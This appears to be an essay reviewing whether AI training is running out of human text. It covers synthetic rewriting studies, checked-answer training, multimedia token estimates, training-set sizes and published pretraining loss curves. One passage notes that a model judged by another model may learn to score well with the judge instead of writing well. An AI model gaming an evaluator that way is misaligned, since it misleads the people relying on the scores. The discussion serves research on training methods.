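Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter with a billion parameters. They rewarded it for good writing, for faithfulness to the source, and for text that the model in training had yet to learn. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and produced a fresh batch. Each model had only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text. Judging by scores on nine tests of knowledge and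 reasoning, rewriting was worth this many times as much text as repetition:

| Model | Human text available | Gain over repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 5.2 times |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 3.4 times |

The largest model averaged 58.6%, compared with 54.5% for repetition and 57.8% for a model trained on unlimited fresh human text. The gains stopped after three rounds of updates, and the rewrites were still somewhat less varied than the originals. Without the reward for faithfulness, the smallest model's gain fell from 5.2-fold to 2.1-fold.

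The multiples also shrink as the models grow, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. A bigger worry is that the rewriter was built from an existing model already trained on a far larger corpus. Some knowledge from that corpus may have entered the rewrites, despite the reward for faithfulness. A lab building the world's most capable model has no model trained on more text to use as a rewriter.

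In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely removed this advantage. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens of human text, then showed it only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. They used only web pages archived before 2023 to limit model-written text in the human corpus.

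Rewrites still helped at every size up to 3 billion parameters. With human text alone, the models began to overfit once the computing budget exceeded three passes. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at three passes to 71% at 24, where the loss was still falling slightly. On question-answering tests, though, human text alone did better until the budget exceeded six passes. Rewriting also helped less with a second collection of web text, which Roberts and colleagues take as a hint that it helps less when the human text is already strong.

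The largest test trained a model with 22 billion parameters, this time with plenty of human text and an outside rewriter. A mixture with 32% rewrites gave the lowest loss on general text, 0.983 bits per byte (loss counted per byte of text instead of per token), compared with 1.061 for human text alone. Qin and colleagues had forecast that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters, which was too pessimistic. Other limits look firmer. When a separate team, also led by a researcher named Qin, gave existing models more and more synthetic mathematics text, the gains leveled off near 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of Qwen3's training set.

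### Answers that a program can check

A rewrite can't contain a fact that neither the document nor the rewriter had. In mathematics and programming, labs can get past this limit because software can check the answers. They take a problem with a known answer, have the model attempt it many times, discard the wrong attempts, and train on the rest. For code, they keep the attempts that pass the tests. Labs also use these checks in reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

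The new information comes from checking the model's answers. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, picking out the successful one supplies log₂ 64 = 6 bits that the model didn't have. Checking adds no information if the model always solves the problem, and if it never does, there is no correct attempt to learn from. So the method works best on problems the model solves only some of the time, and somebody has to find harder ones as the model improves.

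DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human examples by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who had won. Its AlphaGeometry system learned from millions of synthetic theorems and proofs, and in 2024 it solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Results for language models have been more mixed. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Avi Singh and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own checked solutions, and Villalobos and colleagues cite the work as evidence that the returns can diminish or turn negative. The models eventually overfit to the limited set of problems.

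Prose is harder because no program can check whether an essay is insightful or a character believable. Labs can use another model as a judge, but the model in training may learn to score well with the judge instead of writing well. Yu and Xiong had a similar problem when they trained their rewriter without a reward for faithfulness. The average similarity score between its rewrites and their sources fell from 0.68 before training to 0.52. Adding the faithfulness reward raised it to 0.75. They could make this correction because they could compare every rewrite with its source, but a new essay has no source. Andersen's claim that nothing can replace new human writing is therefore much stronger for good prose, his subject, than for mathematics or code.

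### Pictures, video and speech

The web also holds many images and videos. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. For images, they assumed that people take a couple of trillion pictures a year, each worth about 30 tokens. The 30-token figure is a compromise between an estimate that an image holds at least three tokens' worth of information and the hundreds of tokens that image software typically uses.

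For video, they took the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, assumed ten years at that rate, and divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to cover other sites. They wrote that a second of video is worth about 30 tokens, but their published total matches 10 tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second, the total would be about 4,000 trillion tokens.

They doubt that these sources would prevent a shortage, because the totals are of roughly the same order of magnitude as the raw stock of web text, and growing demand would quickly use up an addition of that size. Even if every token-equivalent were as useful as a token of text, the published totals would delay exhaustion by only about 20 months, and the higher figure for video by about two and a half years. People could record far more video, since the camera sensors made in 2020 alone could capture around 1,000 times the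 existing stock in a year, but most of that footage would show little of interest.

It's also unclear how much pictures teach a model about language. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2023 that several other kinds of data have some synergy with text when a model trains on an even mix of the two. The best-measured benefit comes from computer code, which, like text, is written in symbols. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of text, even on purely natural-language tests.

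Speech is more promising, because a transcript is ordinary human language, and Gwern reasonably named film and television as barely used material. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or roughly 2 to 3 tokens a second. If ten years of YouTube uploads were all talking, the transcripts would come to about 26 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the effective stock. Scaling up to the whole web by traffic share gives about 370 trillion, including music, silence and repeats. Even if transcripts were as useful as web pages, that many tokens would postpone exhaustion by only about seven months.

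## Has the shortage of text slowed AI?

Labs could run out of text without AI slowing down, or the reverse, so the two need separate evidence. The sizes of training sets show how close labs have come to using up the available text. How well newer models predict text and what they can do show whether progress has slowed.

### Training sets since 2023

Companies that let anyone download their models often disclose how many tokens the models were trained on. The table compares some of these totals with Epoch AI's two estimates of the supply of text. The 2022 forecast used an estimate of nine trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens, and the 2024 forecast used an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens.

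| Model | Released | Training tokens | Share of 2022 stock | Share of 2024 stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 12% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 18% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 133% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 132% | 5% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 320% | 12% |
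| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 253% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | about 32 trillion | 284% | 11% |

The largest token total in the table grew about 26-fold in the 26 months from LLaMA to Qwen3, or 4.5-fold a year. It then stopped growing, and the two models from 2026 trained on slightly fewer tokens than Qwen3. At the forecast's growth rate, the largest training sets would have reached between 58 and 86 trillion tokens that year.

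Qwen3's training set is 12% of the effective stock, so text does not seem to be running out. But the effective stock counts the benefit of repetition. Without that, the 2024 estimate is roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable text, or only 50 trillion if nine tenths of the web is junk. Qwen3's total is a third of the first number and nearly three quarters of the second, though the human-written part is smaller because the total includes text generated by earlier Qwen models. I suspect good new web text had become harder to find, but stricter filtering would also produce a smaller training set.

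The companies with the strongest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish how many tokens they train on. Patel and Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, and compare such a model to a container ship carrying "hundreds of trillions of tokens". If that is literally true, some closed labs have already trained on as many tokens as the effective stock contains. But the number comes from an analogy, and a total that large would probably include repeated passes, synthetic data and images.

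### Which dates have passed?

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022: high-quality text, median | 2024 | Passed; training sets outgrew the estimated stock that April |
| 2022: high-quality text, cautious date (the one Andersen used) | 2027 | Weeks away |
| 2022: low-quality text | 2030–2050 | Not reached |
| 2024: effective stock, with hundredfold overtraining | 2025 | Passed; the open models above were nowhere near the stock |
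| 2024: effective stock, median | 2028 | Not reached, though the 80% range began in 2026 |

The 2022 forecast predicted the size of training datasets well. Its two median dates were in early and mid-2024, and Llama 3's training dataset passed 11 trillion tokens in April 2024. But Meta hadn't used up the world's books, papers and good code by then, because it had trained mostly on filtered web pages.

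The 2024 forecast is harder to judge, because its median date is still more than a year away and closed labs don't publish the training totals needed to check it. An open model would need nine times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4 to reach 300 trillion by 2028, which looks unlikely after a year without growth.

Some languages have much less text than others. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that supplies much of the text in many training sets, classifies about 5% of its pages as Chinese, compared with more than 40% as English. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside crawlers can't reach it. If 5% of the effective stock is Chinese, that's 15 trillion tokens, less than half the size of Qwen3's training set. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages, and a model of that size trained on Chinese alone would already have run out of text.

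### The case that pretraining had stalled

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company that year, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data doesn't, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end. Sutskever suggested synthetic data, AI agents and using more computing power when a model answers a question as possible ways forward, and didn't predict that AI would stop improving.

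A month later, Caputo (2025) similarly wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning models instead. Caputo worried that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that more capable systems would come from bigger pretraining runs.

GPT-4.5 then seemed to prove the point. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far and charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Many users liked its writing and broader knowledge, but it trailed the company's much smaller reasoning models in mathematics and programming. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers within five months.

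### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Until then, outsiders could only guess at what had happened to pretraining. Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt loss as a common measure of progress and to base shared safety standards on it.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the true next token a probability of 37%. At 0.91 the probability is 40%, and at 0.76 it is 47%. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

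The evaluation organization METR fitted two connected straight lines to the record of the loss for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR later widened this estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news summary *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

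The record supports the pessimists of 2024 more than one might expect. Nearly all the early improvement came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka read the same chart as vindication. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), he recalls saying throughout the previous year that pretraining was merely boring, not plateauing. He is clearly right about OpenAI in 2026, but "plateau" seems a fair description of 2023 to 2025, except for GPT-4.5.

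### Is the fall real, and did it come from text?

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Andersen's essay was about good prose, and a model can get better at predicting code simply because its developers put more code in the training set. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection soon after OpenAI published the chart.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only material from after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one of the three generally did well on the others, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's improvement is confined to code. However, the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and bigger models tend to predict everything better, so a strong correlation doesn't rule out that OpenAI shifted its training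 toward code.

The plateau may also be partly an effect of how the loss was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each one covers more text. If GPT-4o's tokens were 10% longer on this code, its loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.82 in GPT-4's tokens, and much of the apparent stall would disappear. The change can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

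Even an accurate loss curve doesn't show why loss fell. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would at least distinguish bigger runs from better ones. Patel and Han tried to measure the separate contributions of data and model design at a small scale. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

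"Better data" here mostly means larger scrapes of the web and better filtering. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, while the 2025 one drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. That would make data the main source of past progress, as Andersen assumed, but the gains came from finding and selecting text that people had already written. Patel and Han warn that filtering a fixed web can improve the data only so much, and that pretraining would lose its main source of improvement if synthetic data helped little, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

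Their largest runs used about 1/60,000 of the computing used to train Chinchilla, and they suspect that filtering matters less for big models, which can learn from mediocre text as well. So it would be a mistake to apply the factor of twelve to OpenAI's models.

A less dramatic explanation for the 2026 fall is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once, with far more computing power available than its previous runs had used. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research, and METR's lines bend in February. If the improvement from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is spread evenly from March 2023 to November 2026, the rate is about 0.04 a year,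 roughly twice the earlier rate and a quarter of the later one.

Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. On 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If the whole industry had run short of text in 2024, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too.

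This doesn't fully rule out the shortage of text as a cause of OpenAI's stall. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the company was struggling to find enough good data for its next big model, and was paying people to write new code and solve mathematics problems. Perhaps data was one of the problems that OpenAI eventually fixed. Whatever the cause, the stall ended without any sudden increase in human writing.

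### Progress without lower loss

While OpenAI's loss was flat, its models kept getting more capable. The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o, from May 2024, and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that their losses were about the same but that they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The figures come from Kaplan's post, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of it, makes clear:

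| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. On Epoch AI's own version, o3 scores 147, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore slightly larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

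The table also gives reason to reconsider GPT-4.5. It predicted text better than any of the other three and outscored GPT-4o by 10 points, so the bigger pretraining run did work. Reinforcement learning raised scores more, and in a model that was much cheaper to use. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much progress doesn't depend on lower loss. Among models with equal loss, capability rose by 6.9 points for each year of later release, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. On those numbers, about half of recent progress would have continued even if pretraining had stopped improving. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed labs, which may have more to gain from reinforcement learning or may already have made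 the easy gains.

Reinforcement learning helps more on some tasks than others. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems, which models must solve without outside tools and with only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits.

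The speed-ups also came at different times, neither of which matches the bend in OpenAI's loss. The blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote the 2022 post on Chinchilla, observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both.

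Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026, when the loss trend bent, METR researchers report in a note of 5 December 2026 that Techkoll summarizes. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem, which can raise test scores with little change in loss. Epoch AI's index has kept climbing since GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.
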